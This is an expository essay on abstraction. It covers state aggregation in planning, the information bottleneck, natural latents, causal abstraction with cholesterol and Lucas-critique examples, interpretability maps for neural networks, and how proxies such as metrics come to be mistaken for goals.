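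| What states in a group have in common | What the grouping preserves |
|---|---|
| The same immediate reward for each action, and the same chances of moving to each group | The whole dynamics, as far as rewards and movement between groups go |
| The same expected total from each action, for every policy followed afterwards | The value of acting well or badly |
| The same expected total from each action, if the best choices follow | The value of every action, including the second best |
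| The same best action, with the same value | What to do and what it is worth |
| The same best action | What to do |

The last grouping can mislead a planner, even though it seems to keep everything needed to act well. Suppose a visitor stands in a hall with two doors. Each leads to a room with a box, and in both rooms the best thing to do is open it. The left box contains £10 and the right box contains £2. An attendant also pays £1 to anyone who takes the right-hand door, so going left is worth £10 and going right is worth £3.

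The two rooms have the same best action, so the coarsest grouping lets us treat them as one room. If we average the boxes, the combined room contains £6. In this reduced model, both doors lead to the same room, and the attendant pays £1 for using the right-hand one. A planner using the model values the left door at £6 and the right at £7, goes right, and ends up £7 worse off than by going left. Changing the weights in the average wouldn't help, because the right-hand door would look £1 better whatever the combined room was worth.

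The instructions "in the hall, go left; in a room, open the box" are the best policy and use only the combined room, but nobody could have worked them out from the reduced model. Li and colleagues proved that this can happen only with the coarsest of the five groupings. With the other four, the best policy in the reduced model is also best in the full problem. In the example, even the second-coarsest grouping would have kept the rooms separate, because opening one box is worth £10 and opening the other £2.

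The coarser groupings also discard information that may be needed if something changes. Suppose both boxes contain £10, but in one room a visitor who leaves the box shut can take £5 from a table. The best action and its value are the same in both rooms, so the second-coarsest grouping combines them. If somebody glues the boxes shut, one room is worth £5 and the other nothing, but the combined description doesn't record that difference. Keeping the value of every action would have preserved it.

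In practice, two situations rarely have exactly the same values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact groupings then simplify nothing, and they study groupings of similar states instead. The hall example suggests why this can work. If the right-hand box contained £8.80, a visitor using the reduced model would still go right, but would get a total of £9.80 instead of £10. When a single choice depends on the grouping, the loss cannot exceed the difference between the rooms. A planner who makes many such choices can lose a little each time, so longer plans require the grouped states to be more similar.

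### Trading size against relevance

If a summary may be slightly wrong, we need a way to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much simplicity. The *information bottleneck* does this with a formula. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. (One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip.) For a full state L and a question Q, it chooses the rule for producing a summary T that minimises

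I(L; T) − β I(T; Q).

The first term measures the summary's size, meaning how much of the full state it retains. The second measures how much the summary reveals about the answer. β sets how many bits of size we accept for one bit of relevance. When β is small, the best summary retains nothing about the state. As β grows without limit, the solution approaches the smallest sufficient summary.

The full record of the ten independent coin flips contains about 8.4 bits. The count of ones contains about 3.5 bits and keeps all the information the record holds about the next flip, which is only about 0.22 bits. A cruder summary records just whether ones were in the majority, in the minority or tied with zeros. It contains about 1.3 bits, including 0.17 bits about the next flip, so it keeps roughly three-quarters of the relevant information in well under half as many bits as the count. Of these options,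 keeping nothing scores best under the formula if β is below about 8, the cruder summary if β is between about 8 and 41, and the count if β is higher.

But a gambler who wins £1 for guessing the next flip correctly has no reason to pay anything for the count. The best guess is always whichever side has come up more often, and the cruder summary includes that. Moving from the count to the cruder summary loses nearly a quarter of the relevant information by the bottleneck's measure, but the decision loss is zero.

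A signal can also carry little information and still matter a lot to a decision. A perfect alarm for a fire that breaks out on one night in 10,000 supplies only about 0.0015 bits a night on average, because on nearly every night it confirms what the householder already expected, but it could save the house. Relevance measured in bits is a proxy for usefulness, and a sensible one when nobody knows what choices people will use the summary for. If we know the choices and the stakes, decision loss is the better guide.

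### Does the purpose settle everything?

Sufficiency, decision loss and the information bottleneck all need somebody to supply a question or a set of stakes, which suggests that there are as many good abstractions as there are purposes. John Wentworth accepts that an abstraction needs a set of questions, but argues that the world determines much of what an abstraction keeps. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he proposes that in practice we keep the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it and discard the rest.

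If someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor affect anything more than a few microns away only through the numbers they represent. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because from so far away only each star's total mass and centre of mass matter. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end without knowing the route through the Bay Area, as long as they know which highway they will arrive on and roughly when.

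Formally, a summary f(X) of some part of the world X must satisfy P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y that is far from X, where "far" can mean distant in space or time, or separated by many intermediate steps. This is the definition of sufficiency again, but applied to questions about what is happening elsewhere instead of a question that a particular user has chosen.

Wentworth's favourite example is again a gas, now in a sealed container. Collisions quickly magnify tiny differences between molecules, so the exact state of one small region soon becomes useless for predicting anything in another. Only the temperature and a few other quantities, such as the amount of gas, remain useful. An engineer worried about the container bursting, a chemist timing a reaction and a child about to touch the metal have very different purposes, but they can all use the same short summary because none of them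 can use anything else.

The claim that such summaries are usually short is about our universe, and nobody could prove it from the definition alone. Wentworth presents it that way in his slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, and adds that something like it must often be true for science to work as it does. This is fair, although scientists presumably spend most of their time on the parts of the world where short summaries work.

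### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact theorems for a more recent version of the idea. It describes two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain the observations differently. Each uses *latents*, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. The theorems cover when Alice, without knowing Bob's model, can be sure that her latent corresponds to something in it.

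Suppose they both divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent, so the latent accounts for everything that connects them. *Redundancy* means we can work out the latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

In the gas, X₁ and X₂ might be two well-separated regions. A thermometer in either one gives nearly the same temperature, which is approximate redundancy. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of the molecules in the other, which is approximate mediation. So temperature is approximately a natural latent.

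The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. In the exact case, suppose Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but either one alone reveals the value of Alice's latent. The values revealed by X₁ and X₂ must therefore always match, and independent values can always match only if they are already fixed. So Bob's latent determines Alice's.

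It follows that if Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from any latent of Bob's that also accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can choose X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything that connects it to X₂, or he can choose X₂. To guarantee that Alice can calculate her latent in both cases, it must be redundant, meaning that it can be calculated from either part alone.

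When an exact natural latent exists, it is a summary of X₁ that is sufficient for every question about X₂, because we can calculate it from X₁ and, once we have it, the rest of X₁ adds nothing. Any other sufficient summary of X₁ also satisfies mediation, so by the theorem it determines the natural latent. The natural latent is therefore the smallest summary of either part that is sufficient for every question about the other. This is about as close as we can hope to get to an abstraction that doesn't depend on a particular purpose.

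Exact natural latents are rare, so it matters that the theorems also hold approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She starts by assuming every bias is equally likely. The two batches usually give the same result, but they may disagree if the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who sees only one batch has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the other's result. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about Carol's result, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing.

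When flips depend on one another, the count of ones fails one of the two conditions. Suppose we take two long batches of flips from such a coin, separated by a long gap. The proportion of ones will usually be about the same in both, so it roughly satisfies redundancy. But it doesn't satisfy mediation, because both batches also contain information about how readily the coin switches sides, which the proportion leaves out. The two unknown chances, of a one after a one and of a one after a zero, come much closer to satisfying both conditions.

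Sometimes no good natural latent exists. An exact one requires that X₁ and X₂ share a feature that we can determine from either one alone, and that they are independent given that feature. Two batches of five flips of the same coin fall well short of this, because five flips give only a rough idea of the coin's bias.

### Objections to natural abstractions

Wentworth's broader conclusion, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that a wide range of minds will arrive at approximately the same concepts. The theorems show that natural latents translate well where they exist, but not that most useful concepts are natural latents or that most minds will use them. Wentworth and Lorell offer only intuitive reasons to expect minds to converge on natural latents. For example, they suggest that a system with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest summary that still lets it predict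 what it needs to.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they are alike. Its main example is a game on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. A player can move a cursor and flip the colour of the pixel under it. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably divide the grid into top and bottom, and the second into edge and middle. Their abstractions differ because they have different goals, even though they see the same grid and have the same limits on memory.

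This example illustrates decision loss. Each player keeps what its own score depends on, and either would do badly with the other's categories. The example doesn't contradict the theorems. If the game starts with random, independent pixels, no part of the grid contains information about any other part, so the only natural latent is an empty one. The abstractions the players need come entirely from their goals. The example therefore shows that natural latents don't cover every useful abstraction.

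Wentworth replies that minds don't need similar goals to converge, but their goals and surroundings must reward fairly general abilities, and the minds must acquire those abilities. Someone who only flips pixels has little need for the concepts a more general agent would pick up. He also accepts that different senses can delay convergence, but points out that people learned to use the concepts of infrared and radio waves even though they can't see either. He says it would count against the hypothesis if capable minds with different goals failed to converge.

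This makes the hypothesis more precise, but also harder to test. If two systems had different concepts, a defender could say that one of them wasn't general enough. To make the test fair, researchers would have to decide what counts as general before they looked at the concepts.

Another difficulty is that the theorems assume Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth's own *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that people who make nearly the same predictions can have substantially different natural latents. Suppose a cable carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that it works perfectly, so the output matches the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs unrelated noise. Each allows a chance of about one in a quadrillion that the other is right.

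Alice's and Bob's predictions about the million-bit message differ by only about 50 bits on a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But their natural latents differ by a million bits. Alice's is the entire message, since one can read it at either end, while Bob's is empty because, for him, the two ends have nothing in common.

Some readers replied that Alice and Bob should see the cable differently, since each is nearly certain of something the other thinks almost impossible, and 50 bits of evidence is enough to turn odds of a quadrillion to one into even odds. This seems right, so the example is less damaging for people who have learned from much the same evidence. It still rules out a simple guarantee based on that measure of closeness. Wentworth later added a partial repair. He constructs the latents in a particular way and proves a limit on how far they can differ, but the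 limit gets weaker as the number of variables grows, and he calls it mediocre.

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are either both near a point on the left or both near a point on the right. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so the side satisfies redundancy. But we could also describe the pair by their midpoint and the distance between them, as physicists often do. Then only the midpoint reveals the side, and the redundancy disappears. One answer is that space provides a preferred division, since influences usually travel through neighbouring places. That works well for regions of gas, but it is less clear how it would work for subjects such as economics, where "nearby" has no obvious meaning.

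Even in physical space, somebody has to choose the distance. How fast a gear is turning matters to a mechanic standing beside it, but not to anyone in another galaxy. If we keep only what matters extremely far away, we lose most of the things people care about, and if we keep everything that matters a micron away, we have hardly simplified at all. Wentworth is right that purpose alone doesn't determine the abstraction, because nobody can use information that noise has wiped out, whatever their purpose. His argument greatly narrows the range of sensible abstractions, but choosing one still requires some idea of who will use it and where they will be.

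The definitions of sufficiency and natural latents also leave out how hard a calculation is. An encrypted map contains all the information in the original, so it is formally sufficient for every question you could answer with the original, but a traveller without the key can't use it. Similarly, a proof that Bob's latent determines Alice's doesn't guarantee that anyone could compute Alice's from Bob's in a reasonable time. This matters for using natural latents to understand the concepts inside an AI system, one of the applications Wentworth and Lorell have in mind.

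A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* raised a different worry about the computer example, in which nobody needs to know the exact voltages. Computer memory stores ones and zeros as small electrical charges, and programmers normally ignore how those charges behave. But in an attack called row hammer, a program rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows of memory until the electrical disturbance changes the contents of neighbouring rows. The behaviour of the charges has almost no effect on anything far away in ordinary use, but it becomes relevant when somebody finds a way to exploit it.

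## What a summary must keep when someone acts on it

A summary can be sufficient for predicting an outcome and still mislead anyone who tries to change it. Total cholesterol is an example. Blood carries cholesterol mainly in two forms, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), and we can treat the total as their sum. Suppose that a person's risk of heart disease, on an invented scale, is twice their LDL, that HDL has no effect, and that everyone in an untreated population has three times as much LDL as HDL. LDL then makes up three-quarters of the total, so risk is 1.5 times the total. Someone with an HDL of 40 and an LDL of 120 has a total of 160 and a risk of 240. A doctor who knows only the total can predict everyone's risk perfectly.

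Suppose a treatment raises the total by 10. The doctor's formula predicts that risk will rise by 15. But if the treatment raises LDL by 10, risk rises by 20, and if it raises HDL by 10, risk doesn't rise. The formula worked because of the three-to-one ratio, which the treatment changes. Collecting more data from untreated people would not have exposed the problem, because they all have the same ratio.

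The example comes from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004). It treats HDL as protective, which later evidence has put in doubt. LDL and HDL can each be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of them is high. In the paper's invented figures, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 if only LDL is high and 0.1 if only HDL is high. Among untreated people with a medium total, the probability is about 0.61, which is the right prediction for someone we only observe. But if a doctor brings a patient's total to medium, the probability becomes either 0.8 or 0.1, depending on whether LDL or HDL ends up high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*.

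They think an honest answer to "What would a medium total do?" is to give both figures or to say that we can't tell. A randomised trial could hide the ambiguity, because it would produce one figure for the drug it tested and wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might have the opposite effect on heart disease. Drug trials that measure a stand-in for illness run a similar risk. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that early diet experiments did conflict in this way. Some found that raising total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found that it increased it.

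In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines remove the ambiguity for heart disease by making its probability 0.3 whichever form is high, so it no longer matters for that disease how a doctor produces a medium total. But HDL also affects another disease in the example, whose probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. The total is therefore a safe guide to action for heart disease but not for the other disease.

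### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* defines exactly what a summary must preserve when people intervene. It compares two causal models of the same thing, a detailed low-level model and a simpler high-level one.

A causal model has variables, an equation for each variable, and background conditions that it takes as given. In the low-level cholesterol model, B stands for whatever sets a person's cholesterol without treatment. The equations are HDL = B, LDL = 3B and risk = 2 × LDL. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. If a doctor sets LDL to 130, LDL no longer depends on B, but risk is still twice LDL. The high-level model has only two equations, total = 4B and risk = 1.5 × total.

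We then need two maps. The first, usually called τ, turns each low-level state into a high-level state, here by adding HDL to LDL and leaving the risk unchanged. The second, ω, matches each low-level intervention with a high-level one. For example, setting HDL to 40 and LDL to 130 corresponds to setting the total to 170.

The high-level model is a causal abstraction if intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. For every intervention *i* that we care about, and whatever the background conditions,

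τ(low-level result of *i*) = high-level result of ω(*i*).

The table checks this for a person whose B is 40.

| Intervention | Low-level result, summarised | High-level result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Total 160, risk 240 | Total 160, risk 240 |
| Set HDL to 40 and LDL to 130 | Total 170, risk 260 | Total 170, risk 255 |
| Set HDL to 50 and LDL to 120 | Total 170, risk 240 | Total 170, risk 255 |
| Set HDL to 42.5 and LDL to 127.5 | Total 170, risk 255 | Total 170, risk 255 |

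The model fails in the second and third rows, and changing its formula wouldn't help. Both interventions set the total to 170, so any high-level model must predict the same risk for both, but the real risks differ by 20.

The last row suggests that the total would pass the test if every treatment doctors could use kept the three-to-one ratio. The alternative is to choose a better summary. A model that keeps LDL and drops HDL gives the right risk for every treatment in the table and is no more complicated than the one that uses the total.

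Causal abstraction defines precisely when a summary stays faithful as people act on it, but only after someone has listed the possible actions. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that allowing more interventions would break each of the abstractions they prove exact.

One of their theorems covers averages, which are probably the most common summaries. Suppose three taps feed two tanks. One tap may fill mostly the left tank and another mostly the right, but every litre ends up in one of the tanks. The average amount in the tanks is then 1.5 times the average amount from the taps, however we adjust the individual taps. But if one tap leaked half its water onto the floor, the average in the tanks would also depend on which taps we opened. The theorem lets us average the causes in a linear model like this if a unit of each has the same total effect on the outcomes. LDL and HDL fail this condition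 because a unit of LDL adds 2 to the risk and a unit of HDL adds nothing.

### How strict the definition should be

Rubenstein and colleagues call their version of causal abstraction an *exact transformation*. Their models include probabilities for the background conditions, and the two routes must lead to the same probabilities for every result. Every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart. The matching must preserve order, so if one intervention consists of another plus something extra, their counterparts must be related in the same way. They show that without this rule, leaving the real system alone could correspond to intervening in the high-level model.

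Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose we have a model of the tides and a model of a bakery. In each, only one set of background conditions has any chance of occurring, and the only "intervention" we consider is to do nothing. Each model then has a single possible outcome. If we map every state of the tides to the bakery's one outcome, the bakery model is an exact transformation of the tides model, and the same works in reverse.

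Beckers and Halpern require a match for every possible assignment of probabilities to the low-level background conditions, so that nobody can get a match by choosing convenient probabilities. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) proposes a different framework, which avoids that problem because its consistency condition doesn't depend on probabilities.

Another of their examples shows that this isn't enough. In one model, a switch controls a lamp. In the other, the switch and lamp are unconnected, but we only allow interventions that turn both on or both off. If we match "turn on the switch" in the first model with "turn on the switch and the lamp" in the second, the results always agree, even though the switch has no effect on the lamp in the second model.

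The trick works because the modeller chose ω separately from τ. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention leaves some low-level states possible, and τ maps these to a set of high-level states. If that set is exactly what some high-level intervention would leave possible, the two interventions correspond. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no counterpart. In the lamp example, τ leaves every state unchanged, so turning on only the switch in the low-level model can correspond only to doing the same in the high-level model, which rules out the false match.

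Beckers and Halpern call the result a *τ-abstraction* if every high-level state also represents at least one low-level state. A *strong* abstraction must work for every high-level intervention, and for every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart. A *constructive* abstraction is a strong one that also sorts the low-level variables into separate groups and calculates each high-level variable from its own group. They expect constructive abstractions to be the most useful in practice.

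They also conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, perhaps under a few technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, but these refute the conjecture only if they meet any such conditions.

The strictest definition of abstraction isn't always the right one to use. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. Setting only the mass doesn't fix either energy, since the velocity and height could still be anything, so under their rule it corresponds to doing nothing at the high level. But doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies, so this is not a strong abstraction. It does work if we consider only interventions that set all three low-level variables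 together, and Beckers and Halpern regard it as a sensible abstraction on those terms. The concept of energy is worth keeping even though someone might swap the object for a heavier one, but a person who plans to do that needs to know the mass.

### Measuring the error

Few real summaries would pass an exact test. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest requiring the two routes to agree only approximately, because a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be more useful than an accurate but complicated one. To measure the error, we can find the distance between the two routes' results for each intervention and combine these distances into one number.

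In the cholesterol example, the error in predicted risk is 5 for the treatment that raises LDL and 15 for the one that raises HDL. The average error is 10 if doctors use the treatments equally often, but 6 if nine patients in ten receive the one that raises LDL, so the average may become out of date when doctors change what they prescribe. The largest error, 15, doesn't depend on how often doctors use each treatment, but it may come from a treatment that nobody would ever use.

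Any model based on the total has to predict the same risk for both treatments, because both give a total of 170. The actual risks are 260 and 240, so the best compromise is 250, which is wrong by 10 each time. More data can't reduce that error, because it comes from adding LDL and HDL together.

The choice of ω also matters here, because a modeller who can match interventions freely may be able to make the error look small. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) builds on τ-abstractions because of a related concern that exact transformations are arguably too flexible.

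### The Lucas critique

Economists met the same problem when they used statistical models to advise governments. Unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. Many large models of the economy implied that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that such models could forecast well and still provide no useful information about the effects of a policy change.

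He illustrated this with a model of output, which tends to be high when unemployment is low. Each seller sees the price of their own goods but not the general level of prices. If their price rises more than expected, they can't tell whether demand for their goods has grown or all prices have risen. They produce more only to the extent that they think their price has risen relative to other prices.

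Suppose sellers raise output by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in what they take to be their relative price. Suppose also that relative prices and the general price level are equally unpredictable, so sellers attribute half of any surprise to each. Then, approximately,

output above normal = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. If people have long expected inflation of 2 per cent, output will be 1 per cent above normal in a year when inflation is 4 per cent. An economist who knows nothing about expectations will find a dependable relationship in the data and can use it to make good forecasts.

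The economist's formula also predicts that permanent inflation of 6 per cent would keep output 2 per cent above normal, but this would hold only while people expected 2 per cent inflation. Once they expect 6 per cent, output returns to normal and inflation stays at 6 per cent. A more erratic policy would also weaken the relationship. If the variance of the general price level rose to three times that of relative prices, sellers would attribute only a quarter of any surprise to their relative price, and the 0.5 in the formula would fall to 0.25.

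"Set inflation to 6 per cent" is therefore as ambiguous as "set total cholesterol to 170", because its effect depends on expected inflation, which the summary leaves out. Leaving it out did not harm forecasts while expectations were steady, just as leaving out the separate cholesterol levels did no harm while their ratio was fixed.

Lucas makes a similar argument about tax credits for investment. Firms have a reason to hurry their investment if they expect a credit to end soon, but not if they expect it to be permanent. Using an annual cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent, he calculated that introducing a credit that firms expect to be brief could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas thought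 a more realistic delay would probably reduce them. Even so, an economist who used the estimated effect of a permanent credit to predict the effect of a temporary one could be badly wrong.

Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well. He thought this was partly because forecasters kept adjusting them as new data arrived, which helps with next year's forecast but doesn't show what an untried policy would do. Lucas also gave a reason to expect the breakdowns Goodhart had described the year before: people change their decisions when they understand that policy has changed.

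The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how large these changes are or how quickly they happen. Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. Keynesian economists later tried to test how much such changes mattered and questioned whether they explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. A relationship that shifts slowly may still be good enough for a decision about next year.

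Adding expectations to the model is harder than replacing total cholesterol with LDL, because expectations are harder to measure. Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of a policy well if it followed a stable rule that people understood, because economists could then work out what people would expect. He saw no reason to hope for accurate predictions about policies that governments improvise.

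### Maps that do all the work

The maps between states have so far been simple, such as adding two numbers, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to be. Suppose someone claims that a clock can square numbers and provides a chart for reading it, which gives 9 when the hand points to 3 and 16 when it points to 4. The person who wrote the chart did all the squaring, but the claim still survives interventions, because if we push the hand to 5, the chart gives 25.

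Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that causal abstraction has this weakness when researchers use it to explain neural networks. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers propose an algorithm the network might be following, then look for a reversible map that re-encodes a layer's activations so that some of the new numbers represent a step in the algorithm.

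To test a map, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy the numbers for one step of the algorithm from one run into the other. They convert the result back into activations, let the network finish, and check whether its output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The proportion of swaps that match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, a practical measure of approximate causal abstraction.

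Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, there is a perfect map between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The network solves the task.
- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
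- The steps of the algorithm can be lined up with the layers of the network.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces different activations. A complicated enough map can identify the input from them and compute what the algorithm would have calculated, so the map already contains the algorithm, as the clock's chart does. After a swap, the map can convert the new numbers into activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm requires.

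A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean researchers would ever find one, so Sutter and colleagues also tried training maps on real networks. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. They tested language models from the Pythia family with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, they reached 100 per cent accuracy even on untrained models with random parameters.

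In the largest model, a powerful non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained. The linear result is more informative because it depended on what the model had learned.

The maps also worked on new sentences, so they did not simply memorise their training examples. But accuracy was low when the new sentences contained names absent from those examples. The algorithm works for any names, so a map that fails on new ones is poor evidence that the network follows the algorithm.

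Given these results, the map needs limits. Researchers could require each step of the algorithm to have a separate group of neurons, as in a constructive abstraction, but networks often spread information across many neurons. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps if there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they think researchers may have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do so. Testing maps on new kinds of input would help, as would trying the same kind of map on an untrained network. If researchers can find the algorithm there too, finding it in the trained network is weak evidence that the network uses it.

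Even linear maps need these checks. In the Pythia experiments, they sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself, which suggests that they too may have learned part of the task instead of finding it in the network.

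## How a convenient measure comes to be taken for the thing itself

A doctor who tracks a patient's total cholesterol knows, if asked, that it isn't heart disease. But people who work with a proxy every day can lose sight of the difference. They may unknowingly answer an easier question than the one they face, come to treat a performance measure as the strategy behind it, or begin to want the number for its own sake.

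### Answering an easier question

In 2002 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that people often deal with a hard question by answering a related one that comes to mind more easily. They called this *attribute substitution*. Someone judging how common a disease is, for example, may go by how easily they can think of people who have had it. People don't choose such a stand-in deliberately, the way an education ministry chooses a test, so they have no reason to ask where it might fail.

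Some well-known evidence comes from the order of survey questions. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and communication*, asked 360 undergraduates about dating and about their lives as a whole. The two answers matched more closely when the dating question came first. A natural explanation is that judging a whole life is hard, and students who had just thought about dating had an easier answer ready. The effect did not appear when the researchers presented the questions as part of one conversation. People normally avoid telling a listener the same thing twice, so a student who has just described their love life may take the next question to be about everything else.

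A related study in 1991 asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The answers correlated at 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a project covering 28 psychological effects, repeated this study with 7,460 people. The correlations were 0.38 with the relationship question first and 0.44 with it second, a small difference in the opposite direction.

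Most of these people had already done other tasks, which might have masked the effect of question order. But among the 470 who did this task first, both correlations were 0.41. A sample of that size can't rule out a modest effect, such as 0.48 against 0.33, but the result is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the original.

On his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack cites a 2005 meta-analysis he wrote with Shigehiro Oishi, which found that earlier questions had only a small effect on answers about well-being and that the pattern varied between studies. He is not a neutral judge of his own paper, but the replication is consistent with it. Nobody in the replication answered the dating question, so it didn't test the 1988 study directly. Still, the two studies share an explanation, and the evidence for it now looks weak.

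Even the original result would not have shown that anyone made a mistake. A relationship is part of a life, so people who think about it when judging their lives are using relevant information, though they may be giving it too much weight.

Another experiment in the same project gives attribute substitution better support. In 1998 Christopher Hsee asked 83 people to imagine a leaving present from a friend. Some imagined a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, and others a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. People who imagined the scarf rated the friend as more generous, giving an average of 5.63 out of 6 against 5.00 for the coat. Klein and colleagues repeated this with 7,646 people and found a slightly larger effect.

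People seem to have judged the present by its place in the shop's price range instead of by what the friend spent. Each person imagined only one present, so nobody could notice that the cheaper one was being rated as more generous. But buying the best scarf in a shop may really be more generous than buying nearly the cheapest coat. If so, people were answering the question as asked, and price was never the right standard.

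### Treating the measure as the strategy

Companies often turn a strategy into performance measures. A chain of garages that wants its customers' trust might track satisfaction survey scores. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) used the word *surrogation* to mean that managers forget such a measure only represents the strategy, and act as though it were the strategy.

Suppose a garage manager can spend her budget on better brake parts, which customers won't appreciate for two years, or on free coffee, which will raise the scores next week. If she buys the coffee to get a bonus, she has an ordinary conflict of interest, and she may know that the brakes would do more for the company. She is engaging in surrogation if she buys it because she has come to think that high scores are the same thing as trust.

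Pay can also encourage managers to mistake a measure for the strategy it represents, an error called surrogation. Choi and colleagues predicted from attribute substitution that managers would be more prone to this error when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. Two experiments supported the prediction.

A manager who uses several measures of the same thing may be less likely to mistake one of them for the thing itself, because the measures sometimes disagree. If survey scores rise while fewer customers return, she has to ask what both numbers were supposed to track. She might never ask this if she had only the survey scores.

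Adding measures doesn't guarantee measuring the right things. If neither the survey nor the number of returning customers reflects the state of the brakes, a manager who remembers that both are proxies may still neglect the brakes. The experiments also don't show how much of the trouble with targets in real companies comes from surrogation and how much from managers knowingly chasing a bonus.

### Wanting the number

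The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a measure can even change what people want. In *Value Capture* (2024), he tells of a couple who wore step counters on a long European holiday. They wouldn't go to the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. He doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

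By his definition, *value capture* happens when three conditions hold:

- A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
- Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified one such as a score.
- That version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

People can undergo value capture willingly. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen puts the last condition more briefly as "the simplified version takes over".

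Not every use of a metric meets these conditions. Someone might count steps to feel healthier, ask after a few months whether it is working, and stop counting if it isn't. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy, because the person still judges the step count by a richer idea of health. But he has noticed that many people start this way and find years later that they have forgotten the larger goal.

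His main example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*, which depends most on new students' grades and admission-test scores and on graduates' employment. He draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who reported that most schools with distinctive missions, such as serving local minority communities, had abandoned them because schools that fell in the rankings quickly lost donations and applicants. Administrators could have given in to that pressure without changing their own values. Most prospective students, however, seemed to care about the rankings directly and to assume that the goal was to get into the "best" school.

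Espeland and Sauder studied applicants' online discussions. Employers also look at rankings, so it can be hard to tell from these discussions whether an applicant wants the rank itself or the job it may bring. Nguyen accepts that some students were only responding to incentives.

Value capture can also happen without changing people's stated values. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her papers by its citations. Nguyen calls this *application capture*. It is very close to surrogation, since the academic and the garage manager can both still name the larger aim, but use a number to judge whether they have achieved it.

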